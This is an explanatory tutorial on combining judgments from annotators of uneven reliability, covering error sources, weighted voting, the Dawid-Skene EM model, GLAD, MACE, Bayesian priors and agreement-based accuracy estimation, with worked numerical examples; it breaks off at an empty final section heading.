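# Learning from many annotators of uneven reliability: class labels, pairwise comparisons and demonstrations

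## What annotators are asked for and how their answers go wrong

Much of machine learning starts from human judgments. A program that recognizes animals in photographs learns from pictures that people have labeled, and companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers. These judgments usually come from more than one person. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), about 25,000 workers supplied the roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, a picture collection that drove large advances in computer vision. They worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

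In this literature, an annotator is anyone who supplies a judgment, including a model that stands in for a person. Other names for an annotator are worker, rater, labeler, teacher and expert. Annotators differ in skill, care and the mistakes they tend to make. The organizer usually has no correct answers to check them against, which is why the annotators are needed. The organizer therefore has to use the same set of answers to estimate both what is true of each item and how far to trust each annotator. The statisticians Dawid and Skene described a way of doing this in the late 1970s that remains one of the most influential.

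### Three kinds of feedback

The simplest request is for a class label. The annotator looks at a photograph and picks one name from a fixed list, say cat, dog or fox.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator judges which of two things is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

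To give a demonstration, the annotator does the task. For example, they might park a car while a computer records how they use the wheel and pedals, or write the answer a chatbot should have given. The system then imitates the demonstration to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Demonstrations carry the most information and take the most work to produce. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer. Developers of language models therefore commonly use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. But a choice between two texts doesn't by itself show how much better the preferred one is, or whether either is good.

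### The data as a table

All three kinds of feedback fit the same layout. Here is a small invented example with class labels:

| Item | Ann. A | Ann. B | Ann. C | Ann. D | Ann. E | Ann. F | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | fox | | fox | | dog | | hidden |
| Photo 2 | | cat | | | dog | | hidden |
| Photo 3 | dog | | | dog | | dog | hidden |
| Photo 4 | | | cat | | | | hidden |
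| Photo 5 | | fox | | | dog | fox | hidden |

Each row is an item to be judged, and each lettered column is an annotator. A query is one question put to one or more annotators. For example, B and E were asked "Which animal is in photo 2?" Redundancy is the number of annotators who answer the same query, which is three for photo 1 and one for photo 4. The last column holds the true label, the right answer that a method assumes exists and tries to infer without seeing it.

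The table's rows show a clear majority for photos 1, 3 and 5, a tie for photo 2 and nothing to compare for photo 4. The columns show that annotator E answered "dog" all three times, twice against two people who agreed with each other. This is a reason to side with B on photo 2, though three answers are weak evidence. Nearly every method for judging annotators without an answer key relies on this sort of inference.

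In a table of comparisons, each item is a pair and each cell contains "left" or "right". In a table of demonstrations, each item is a task and each cell contains a recording. Agreement is harder to define for demonstrations, because two good drivers can park the same car by different routes.

Real tables are far emptier than this one. MultiPref is a public set of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two domain experts and two ordinary crowdworkers gave their preference on each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 227 annotators in total, so four answers per row fill under 2% of the cells. One of the class-label datasets in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) has 98,980 items, 1,960 workers and 569,282 labels. Nearly six labels per item is generous, but it fills only about 0.3% of the cells.

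Some public datasets lack the overlap or the annotator identities needed to compare annotators. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators on several public datasets but had to drop two. In one of them, PRISM, each conversation belongs to a single participant, so no two people rate the same item. The public release of the other, HelpSteer2, contained combined scores without the annotators' identities.

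### Four sources of wrong answers

A random slip is an error without a pattern. The annotator misreads a word, clicks the wrong button or gives an answer late in the day that she would not give the next morning. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one person who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the person had no real opinion about it, which seems right because few people have opinions about a greeting. When ratings are combined, answers like these add noise, as slips do.

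Bias is error that goes mostly in one direction. Annotator E's tendency to choose "dog" is a bias toward one class. For comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early report from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Nobody had expected them to do much fact-checking, and links make an answer look better sourced.

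Models used in place of human annotators have their own biases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second of two answers almost exactly half the time, as expected when the order is random, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Jha showed the same pairs to three other models in both orders, and they reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of the pairs.

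Lack of skill differs from both because it depends on the item. A birdwatcher who never confuses a crow with a gull may be guessing between two species of gull. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project in which people compared summaries, the least proficient annotators agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. On MultiPref, however, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two chatbots were far apart in quality as when they were close. But Jha used the average gap between chatbots, and a chatbot that is better on average can still give an answer that is hard to tell from the other's.

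Finally, some people answer without reading, or in bad faith. A spammer is an annotator whose answers carry no information about the item, whatever the motive. An adversarial annotator is wrong more often than chance. When there are only two options, an adversarial annotator is more useful than a spammer, provided somebody notices the problem. For example, a person who has misunderstood the buttons and always picks the worse answer becomes a good source once the analyst flips the choices.

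Careless workers can now have a language model write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in short surveys run in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI-written text from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a rival marketplace, and from over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm individual cases. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a warning sign. Both studies concern written answers. The rates for comparisons may well be lower, because clicking on "left" takes less effort than writing a paragraph and workers gain less from asking a chatbot.

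A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these causes produced it. Any of the four could lead an annotator to label a picture of a fox "dog". Telling them apart requires the pattern over many answers, which for class labels is usually recorded in a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each answer for each true label. The pattern can also change over time, since *Online Label Aggregation* (2018) ties a worker's reliability to state of mind and motivation as well as expertise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* checked for such drift by including the same type of comparison, a standard model's summary against a human-written one, in most batches. How often annotators preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant.

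### Why averaging removes slips and leaves bias

Suppose that several people rate an item on a 100-point scale. Each rating is the true score, plus a bias *b* that all the raters share, plus a random slip. The slips are independent of each other, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If *n* people rate the item, the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. With a bias of 5 points and slips of 20, the expected squared error is 425 for one rater, 50 for sixteen and 26 for four hundred, of which 25 comes from the bias. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton noticed that the pooled guesses of a crowd at an auction gave the weight of an ox accurately. If everyone there had believed that oxen weigh less than they do, a larger crowd would not have corrected the error.

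Votes behave the same way, but more sharply. If each annotator is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 0.90 at *p* = 0.8. If a shared bias toward the wrong answer lowers *p* to 0.4 on some items, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong answer look certain.

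Biases matter more when annotators share them. If half the annotators favor the left option and half the right, their biases largely cancel. An organizer can also shuffle the order of the options, which makes a shared position bias act almost like random error. Shuffling doesn't help with dead links, because they stay with the answer wherever it appears. Pasted answers are a serious problem, because ten workers who consult the same chatbot may all submit the same opinion.

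Slips do not always balance out either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when annotators rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. This may be because, when the right rating is near 100, a careless answer can only be far off by being too low. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests, but it remains unclear whether the new verdicts were better.

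### How often people disagree

Early work on training language models from preferences mostly ignored differences between annotators. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) cite three projects from 2020 and 2022 that treated all feedback as if it came from one teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

The low end matches *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where annotators disagreed with researchers on 23% of comparisons, and the high end matches the Anthropic report, where they disagreed on about 37%. Part of this gap may come from how the two teams recruited. OpenAI's team trained its annotators on shared examples and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, while Anthropic's chose people for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. The third project,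 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), instead reports how often annotators agreed with each other, which was 72.6% for those who had passed a screening test and 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken one.

In the summary project, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their judgments were hardly a gold standard. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion catches oversights, but it also encourages people to conform, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the disagreements were just mistakes.

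The same project provides a small test of the voting formula. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators were 72% accurate and their errors were independent, the formula would predict 81%. But the researchers also make mistakes, and allowing for these at the rate implied by their 73% agreement with each other lowers the prediction to about 78%, close to the observed 77%. This is a rough calculation from different subsets of the data, and it cannot detect a bias shared by annotators and researchers.

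Those are figures from the field's early years. In three more recent studies disagreement ran from about 29% to 50%, although different ways of counting make the figures hard to line up:

- Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, at over an hour per comparison. Agreement was 71%. A tie against a definite choice counted as half an agreement, and on that scale graders who picked evenly at random among win, loss and tie would reach 56%.
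- On MultiPref, Jha found in 2026 that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The five-point scale included ties, so many of these were not head-on conflicts. Where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did as well, the pairs still named opposite winners on 9.2% of items, and those are probably the easier ones.
- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

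People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They favored the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called that answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference and slipped independently on each choice, 68% agreement would correspond to a slip on one choice in five. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, there is little reason to expect different people to agree much more often than that on similar material.

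None of these rates is an error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreements they examined in *Diverging Preferences* to taste or unclear tasks. Distinguishing such disagreements from mistakes requires dedicated methods.

### What the standard setting assumes

The classic methods simplify all this in three ways, and later sections drop each simplification in turn.

The models for class labels assume that every item has one right answer. This is reasonable for a photograph of a fox, but Ibrahim and colleagues say it can fail in medical diagnosis, the sentiment of a text and the judging of art. The models for pairwise comparisons assume instead that all annotators perceive the same reward, a number for how good each answer is, though some perceive it more clearly than others.

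They also assume that all the data has been collected before the analysis begins. Dawid and Skene's procedure goes back over the whole table at every step. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that its memory use therefore grows with the data, and that it has difficulty when labels keep arriving indefinitely. An organizer who waits for the full table also identifies spammers only after paying them.

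In their simplest form, the methods assume that every annotator answers every query, which hardly anyone can afford. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) instead assumes only a few workers per image. Many methods can leave missing answers out of their sums. Deciding which answers are worth paying for is harder, because it depends on how reliable each annotator is, which the organizer does not yet know.

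## Combining class labels when nobody's accuracy is known

Majority vote, the simplest way to combine several labels for one item, treats all annotators alike, which does harm when some are much better than others. Suppose three people label photographs as "fox" or "dog" and make their mistakes independently. The first is right 90% of the time, the other two 60%. The majority is right in three cases:

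- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the first and exactly one of the others are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- the first is wrong and the other two are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

That adds up to 79.2%. An organizer who had hired only the first annotator would have had 90%, for a third of the money.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose for now that the organizer knows each annotator's accuracy *p*, and that foxes and dogs are equally common. An annotator says "fox" with probability *p* when the photograph shows a fox and with probability 1 − *p* when it shows a dog. An answer of "fox" therefore multiplies the odds of a fox by *p*/(1 − *p*), and an answer of "dog" divides the odds by the same number. Because the annotators err independently, we can multiply their factors together.

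If the first annotator says "fox" and the other two say "dog", the first label multiplies the odds of a fox by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other two divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds of a fox are then 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, although the majority said "dog".

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a vote in which each annotator has the weight

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

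The first annotator's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so six of them would have to agree to outvote the first. An annotator at 50% gets a weight of zero, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, which amounts to flipping their answers. Under these assumptions, no other rule makes fewer errors, because the weighted vote always picks the label that is more probable given the answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing this in 1982. Majority vote is the special case in which everyone has the same accuracy.

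The formula can give extreme weights when *p* is only an estimate. Someone who has passed three test questions out of three has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. For annotators with very few tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyze the weight *p* − ½, which stays finite but undervalues experts. An annotator with 99% accuracy should get about eleven times the weight of one with 60%, but this rule gives only about five times.

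### The Dawid-Skene model

Most projects have no test questions, or too few. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medical records, where several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different things, and nobody can look up the patient's "true" response.

Their model describes how a table of labels comes about. Each item first gets a true label, with class *k* turning up with frequency *f*(*k*). Each annotator who sees the item then gives an answer that depends only on the true label and on that annotator's own confusion matrix. The entry *c*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the probability that annotator *j* answers *l* when the truth is *k*, so every row adds up to 1. Here is an invented one:

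| True label | Answers "cat" | Answers "dog" | Answers "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

This annotator calls nearly half of all foxes dogs. Her "fox" label is strong evidence because she uses it ten times as often for foxes as for dogs. Her "dog" label is weaker evidence, favoring a dog over a fox by only two to one. A single weight per annotator cannot represent this difference.

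The model also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. They will still often agree, because they see the same photograph, but B's mistake on an item must not make C's mistake on it more likely. If several annotators paste answers from the same chatbot, their errors are no longer independent, and the model counts one opinion several times.

Write *x*ᵢⱼ for the answer of annotator *j* on item *i*. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the whole observed table under given frequencies and matrices, is

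*L* = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ *f*(*k*) ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *x*ᵢⱼ).

The product inside the sum includes only the annotators who answered item *i*, so missing answers are left out. The sum over *k* covers every possible true label because nobody observed the actual one.

If the class frequencies and matrices were known, the probability of each class would be easy to calculate for any item. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter worked through a case with two classes, the first making up 20% of items. Two annotators vote for class 1 and a third for class 2. These three answers have probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 on items of class 1, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8 on items of class 2. Multiplying each set together and then by the class frequency gives 0.00975 for class 1 and 0.0768 for class 2, so class 1 has a probability of only 0.11 even though two of the three annotators voted for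 it. Much of this comes from the rarity of class 1, but even with equally common classes its probability would be only 0.34.

With an answer key, one could compute the matrices by counting each annotator's correct and incorrect labels. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) states that the optimal vote and the Dawid-Skene vote use the same formula and differ only in the source of the error rates.

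### Expectation-maximization

Dawid and Skene estimate the error rates from the annotators' labels using expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts with a rough guess at either the true labels or the matrices. It then alternates between estimating the matrices by counting, as if the true labels were known, and estimating the true labels with the formula above, as if the matrices were known.

The E step takes the current frequencies and matrices and computes, for each item, the probability of each class:

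*q*ᵢ(*k*) = *f*(*k*) ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *x*ᵢⱼ) / ∑ₘ *f*(*m*) ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*m*, *x*ᵢⱼ).

The M step treats these probabilities as fractional true labels and counts. With *N* items,

*f*(*k*) = ∑ᵢ *q*ᵢ(*k*) / *N*,

*c*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) = (∑ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over the items that *j* labeled *l*) / (∑ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all the items that *j* labeled).

If an item is a fox with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, it adds 0.7 to the "fox" row and 0.3 to the "dog" row of each annotator who labeled it. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

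No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local peak, a solution that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore stress the choice of starting point, which is usually the majority vote. Another precaution is to run EM from many random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" method, but its slowness is no longer a problem on modern computers. The computation per round grows only in proportion to the size of the data.

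### One round by hand, and why smoothing matters

Three annotators, A, B and C, label five items as class 1 or class 0. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each annotator a single accuracy instead of a confusion matrix and assume the two classes are equally common. The answers for the five items, each written in the order A, B, C, are 111, 110, 001, 000 and 100.

The majority labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A matches them on four items, B on all five and C on three, so simple counting gives accuracies of 0.8, 1 and 0.6. The accuracy of 1 is a problem because it gives B infinite weight, so no number of other annotators can outvote B. The E step then assigns probability 1 to B's answer on every item, and the M step returns the same three accuracies. EM has therefore converged with B treated as infallible on the basis of only five answers, each of which helped to form the majority that B was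 scored against.

The remedy is smoothing: add a small imaginary count to every cell before dividing. With one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer per annotator, the accuracies become 5/7, 6/7 and 4/7. Each annotator's factor is then the ratio of right to wrong: 5/2 for A, 6 for B and 4/3 for C. The E step gives:

| Item | A | B | C | Odds of class 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
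| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 × 6 × 1.333 = 20 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 × 6 / 1.333 = 11.25 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.333 / (2.5 × 6) = 0.089 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 20 = 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 / (6 × 1.333) = 0.3125 | 0.238 |

For each annotator, the M step adds up the probabilities that their answers were right. A said 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, so A's expected number of right answers is 0.952 + 0.918 + 0.918 + 0.952 + 0.238, or about 3.98. Adding the imaginary right answer and dividing by seven gives 0.711. The same calculation gives 0.786 for B and 0.547 for C.

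B's estimated accuracy has fallen, because its label for item 5 no longer counts as certainly correct. The estimates keep shifting over further rounds until C's accuracy reaches 0.5, A's and B's both reach about 0.69, and item 5 has exactly even odds. C agrees with A on two items and with B on three, about as often as random guessing would, so C's vote deserves no weight. Without it, item 5 has one vote each way from two annotators with equal estimated accuracy. Majority vote had labeled item 5 as 0, with no sign that this label was less certain than the one for item 3.

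Papers differ in how much smoothing they add. Passonneau and Carpenter add a fraction of a count to each cell. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models as annotators, set the smoothing value to 2.0 for right answers and 0.5 for each kind of wrong answer. This choice builds in the assumption that the models are better than chance. The study also started EM from 400 human-labeled examples, which is sensible with only two annotators because there is no third to break the tie when they disagree.

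### One accuracy instead of a matrix

With *K* classes, a full confusion matrix has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers per annotator, or 90 for ten classes. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that this model often overfits small datasets, fitting chance patterns in a few answers rather than the annotator's habits. They describe two simpler models. The first has a separate accuracy for each true class and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers, so it needs *K* numbers per annotator. The second, often called the one-coin model, has a single accuracy per annotator, as in the example worked by hand.

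Under the one-coin model with *K* classes, a vote from an annotator of accuracy *p* has weight log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). A vote from an annotator who is right half the time among ten classes therefore counts as much as one from an annotator who is right 90% of the time between two. A vote counts for more when there are more classes because two careless annotators are then less likely to pick the same wrong answer.

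But real annotators tend to make the same mistakes. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* compared simulated annotators whose errors were spread evenly with ones whose errors followed patterns from real workers. The simulation with evenly spread errors underestimated the cost of labeling. If most people who misjudge a fox call it a dog, three votes for "dog" are weaker evidence than the one-coin model implies.

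*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the Dawid-Skene model with majority vote in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the labels. The gap grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. The model can represent this imbalance because it uses a confusion matrix for each annotator instead of a single accuracy.

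### Adding the difficulty of the item

Both versions assume that an annotator does equally well on every item of a class. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, which drops that assumption for questions with two answers. Annotator *j* has an ability *a*ⱼ, item *i* has an easiness *b*ᵢ above zero, and

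P(*j* is right on *i*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ)).

An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of easiness 1, and 62% of the time on an item of easiness 0.25. Ability zero means guessing, and negative ability means being wrong more often than right. EM works as before, except that the M step has no closed-form solution and has to approach the best values in small steps. It is still fast enough that Whitehill and colleagues processed a million images in about ten minutes on one processor core.

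The log-odds that an answer is right are *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ. On any one item, the easiness multiplies every annotator's weight by the same number. If the classes are equally likely beforehand and the abilities are fixed, this changes the probability of the winning label but not which label wins. The main effect of easiness is on the estimated abilities, because a correct answer on an item that everybody gets right is weak evidence of skill.

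Whitehill and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images. Half the images were so easy that everyone labeled them correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, which must be reversed, because a majority vote with 48 good annotators would almost never err. With 48 bad ones, it would mislabel about a fifth of the hard images, or roughly 10% of all images, which is close to the reported 11.2%.

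On that reading, a good annotator's vote on a hard image should count about 18 times as much as a bad one's. A model that ignores difficulty uses accuracies averaged over easy and hard images, 97.5% and 77%, and so gives the good annotator's vote only three times the weight. The crowd therefore outvotes the two experts. The demonstration is fair, but the situation was designed to suit GLAD.

One drawback is that GLAD has to estimate an extra number for every item from that item's few labels. It also has no confusion matrix, so it cannot represent someone who is good at one class and poor at another. Questions with more than two possible answers need an extension that not all software provides. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses a custom extension because the version of GLAD in Crowd-Kit, a free Python toolkit, does not handle such questions.

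### Adding a guessing habit

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, a model designed to detect people who click quickly to earn more. In the model, an annotator copies the true label with probability *t*, and otherwise ignores the item and draws a label from a personal distribution *h*. The annotator therefore gives the right answer *k* with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*h*(*k*) and a wrong answer *l* with probability (1 − *t*)*h*(*l*).

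An annotator with *t* = 0.5 who says "dog" whenever she isn't looking labels every dog correctly and calls half of all cats and foxes dogs. The model gives her "dog" less weight and treats her "fox" as certainly correct, since she never says "fox" by habit. It uses only *K* numbers per annotator. However, it cannot describe someone who confuses particular classes, such as a birdwatcher who mixes up two species of gull and nothing else, because it assumes that every wrong label comes from a habit that ignores the item. Hovy and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a simpler model.

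Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players sort phrases in a text into four classes, such as things newly mentioned and things mentioned before, illustrates why accuracy alone is a poor way to detect spammers. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) looked at seven players who had admitted to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55%, because they nearly always chose the most common class. A one-coin model with four classes would give someone with that accuracy a substantial positive weight. MACE gave the spammer examined in detail a *t* of zero. The Dawid-Skene model also gave that player's answers almost no influence, because the player's matrix had nearly the same row for every true class, so each answer multiplied the probability of every class by nearly the same number.

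### Priors for annotators with few labels

Some annotators in a crowd usually label far more items than others. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a dataset, 933 medical crowd workers cast 496,377 votes, with one worker casting 15,630 and some casting only one. A single vote is not enough to estimate a worker's accuracy, so the method has to rely on a prior belief about it.

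Bayesian versions state that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over accuracies before any answers come in. For a single accuracy, the common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. *Crowd Labeling* (Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini, 2013) explains these as the numbers of right and wrong answers the annotator is imagined to have already given. If the organizer expects about 80% accuracy and sets *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, an annotator with two right answers out of two gets an estimate of 10/12, or 83%, and one with none out of two gets 67%. An annotator with 180 out of 200 gets 188/210, just under 90%, so the prior hardly matters. The Dirichlet distribution is the equivalent prior for a row of a confusion matrix, so smoothing amounts to using a simple prior.

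The priors reflect assumptions about the annotators. Whitehill and colleagues centered GLAD's prior for ability on 1. *CleanPatrick* used a version of GLAD but centered this prior on zero, the level of guessing, because the organizers had little control over who took part. Hovy and colleagues chose *a* = *b* = 0.5 for the probability *t*, which favors values near 0 and 1, on the assumption that people either try or don't. On one set of word-meaning labels, this choice raised the correlation between estimated and actual skill from 0.44 to 0.90.

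A hierarchical model learns the settings from the whole crowd instead of having them chosen by hand. It pulls its estimate of each annotator toward the crowd's average, most strongly for annotators with few labels. This works when the annotators are similar. In Phrase Detectives, a few skilled players made most of the annotations and many much weaker players made the rest, so the average described neither group. The hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene got 89% of the labels right on that data, while the ordinary version got 94%. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) addresses this problem by learning several typical confusion matrices and describing each annotator as a mixture of them. The model can then treat a newcomer with ten labels as similar to the skilled players or to the weaker ones, rather than to a blend of both.

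### Choosing a model

No method came first on all six datasets that Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues (2021), in *A General-Purpose Crowdsourcing Computational Quality Control Toolkit for Python*, used to test Crowd-Kit, so a rule can only supply a sensible first choice. The amount of data sets the main limit. If an annotator's true accuracy on some class is 80%, an estimate from 10 answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points, one from 20 answers 9 points and one from 100 answers 4 points. These figures assume a known answer key; without one, the estimates are shakier. Asking for about 20 answers in each row of the matrix gives the following rough guide for *K* classes of similar size:

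| Labels per annotator | First choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 10 | Majority vote, or one accuracy per annotator with a strong prior |
| From about 10 to 20 × *K* | One accuracy per annotator; MACE if some people seem to click without looking |
| More than about 20 × *K* | Dawid-Skene with a full matrix and light smoothing |

For two classes, the full matrix needs only 40 labels per annotator, so there is seldom a reason to avoid it. For ten classes it needs 200, and for a hundred classes 2,000, which few people supply. If some classes are rare, the choice should depend on how many labels there are for the rarest class that matters. *Split the Labor* (2026) used a compromise when its labels were too sparse for a full matrix. For each class, it recorded only whether a source named that class, named another or abstained.

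GLAD depends instead on the number of labels per item. It is worth trying on questions with two possible answers when items plainly differ in difficulty and each has perhaps ten or more labels. Paun and colleagues could not fit their own difficulty models to Phrase Detectives, where the typical item had seven labels.

The average number of labels per annotator is misleading when a few people do most of the work. The median player of Phrase Detectives supplied 13 labels, far below the 80 that the rule requires for four classes, while the mean was 147. The full matrix still did best there, because the prolific players had given enough answers to estimate theirs. It is more useful to check how many labels each of the annotators behind most of the data has supplied. A prior can compensate for the shortage of labels from the others.

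## When accuracy can be inferred without an answer key

Expectation-maximization scores annotators against labels it derives from their own answers. On some datasets this is circular, but when annotators err independently, the rate at which two of them agree depends on how accurate they both are. With at least three annotators, an organizer can then estimate each one's accuracy from the agreement rates.

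### The three-annotator calculation

Suppose that foxes and dogs are equally common and that each annotator errs equally often on both. Code "fox" as +1 and "dog" as −1, and multiply two annotators' answers to the same photograph. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so over many photographs the average product is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) − (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

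The true labels no longer appear. The number 2*p* − 1 is an annotator's edge over guessing. It is 1 for an annotator who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and negative for an adversarial one.

Take three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose edges are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average product is 0.16 for the first and second, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.04 for the second and third. These three averages are all that the organizer sees. Multiplying the two that involve the first annotator and dividing by the other gives

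0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

which is the square of the first annotator's edge, because the other two edges cancel. The edge is therefore 0.8 and the accuracy 0.9. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 then gives 0.2 for each of the others, or an accuracy of 0.6. Without a single correct answer, the organizer has learned to follow the first annotator instead of the less accurate majority.

Two annotators are not enough to infer each one's accuracy, because an average product of 0.16 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, or 1 and 0.58. Looking at each annotator's answers separately doesn't help, because when the classes are equally common, each says "fox" half the time regardless of accuracy.

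Even with three annotators, the square root of 0.64 could be −0.8. If every edge changes sign, all the products stay the same, so accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 fit the data equally well, with the fox and dog labels swapped. More data cannot distinguish the two solutions, so the organizer has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, apply this assumption by reversing all the estimates whenever the average accuracy is below chance. Starting EM from the majority vote makes the same assumption implicitly.

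The calculation also needs a lot of data when annotators are weak. Over 100 photographs, the average product of two annotators' labels has a standard error of about 0.1, which is much larger than the expected average of 0.04 for the second and third annotators. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 photographs that both have labeled. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the smallest expected average is 0.36, and a few hundred photographs give a usable estimate.

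### More classes and missing labels

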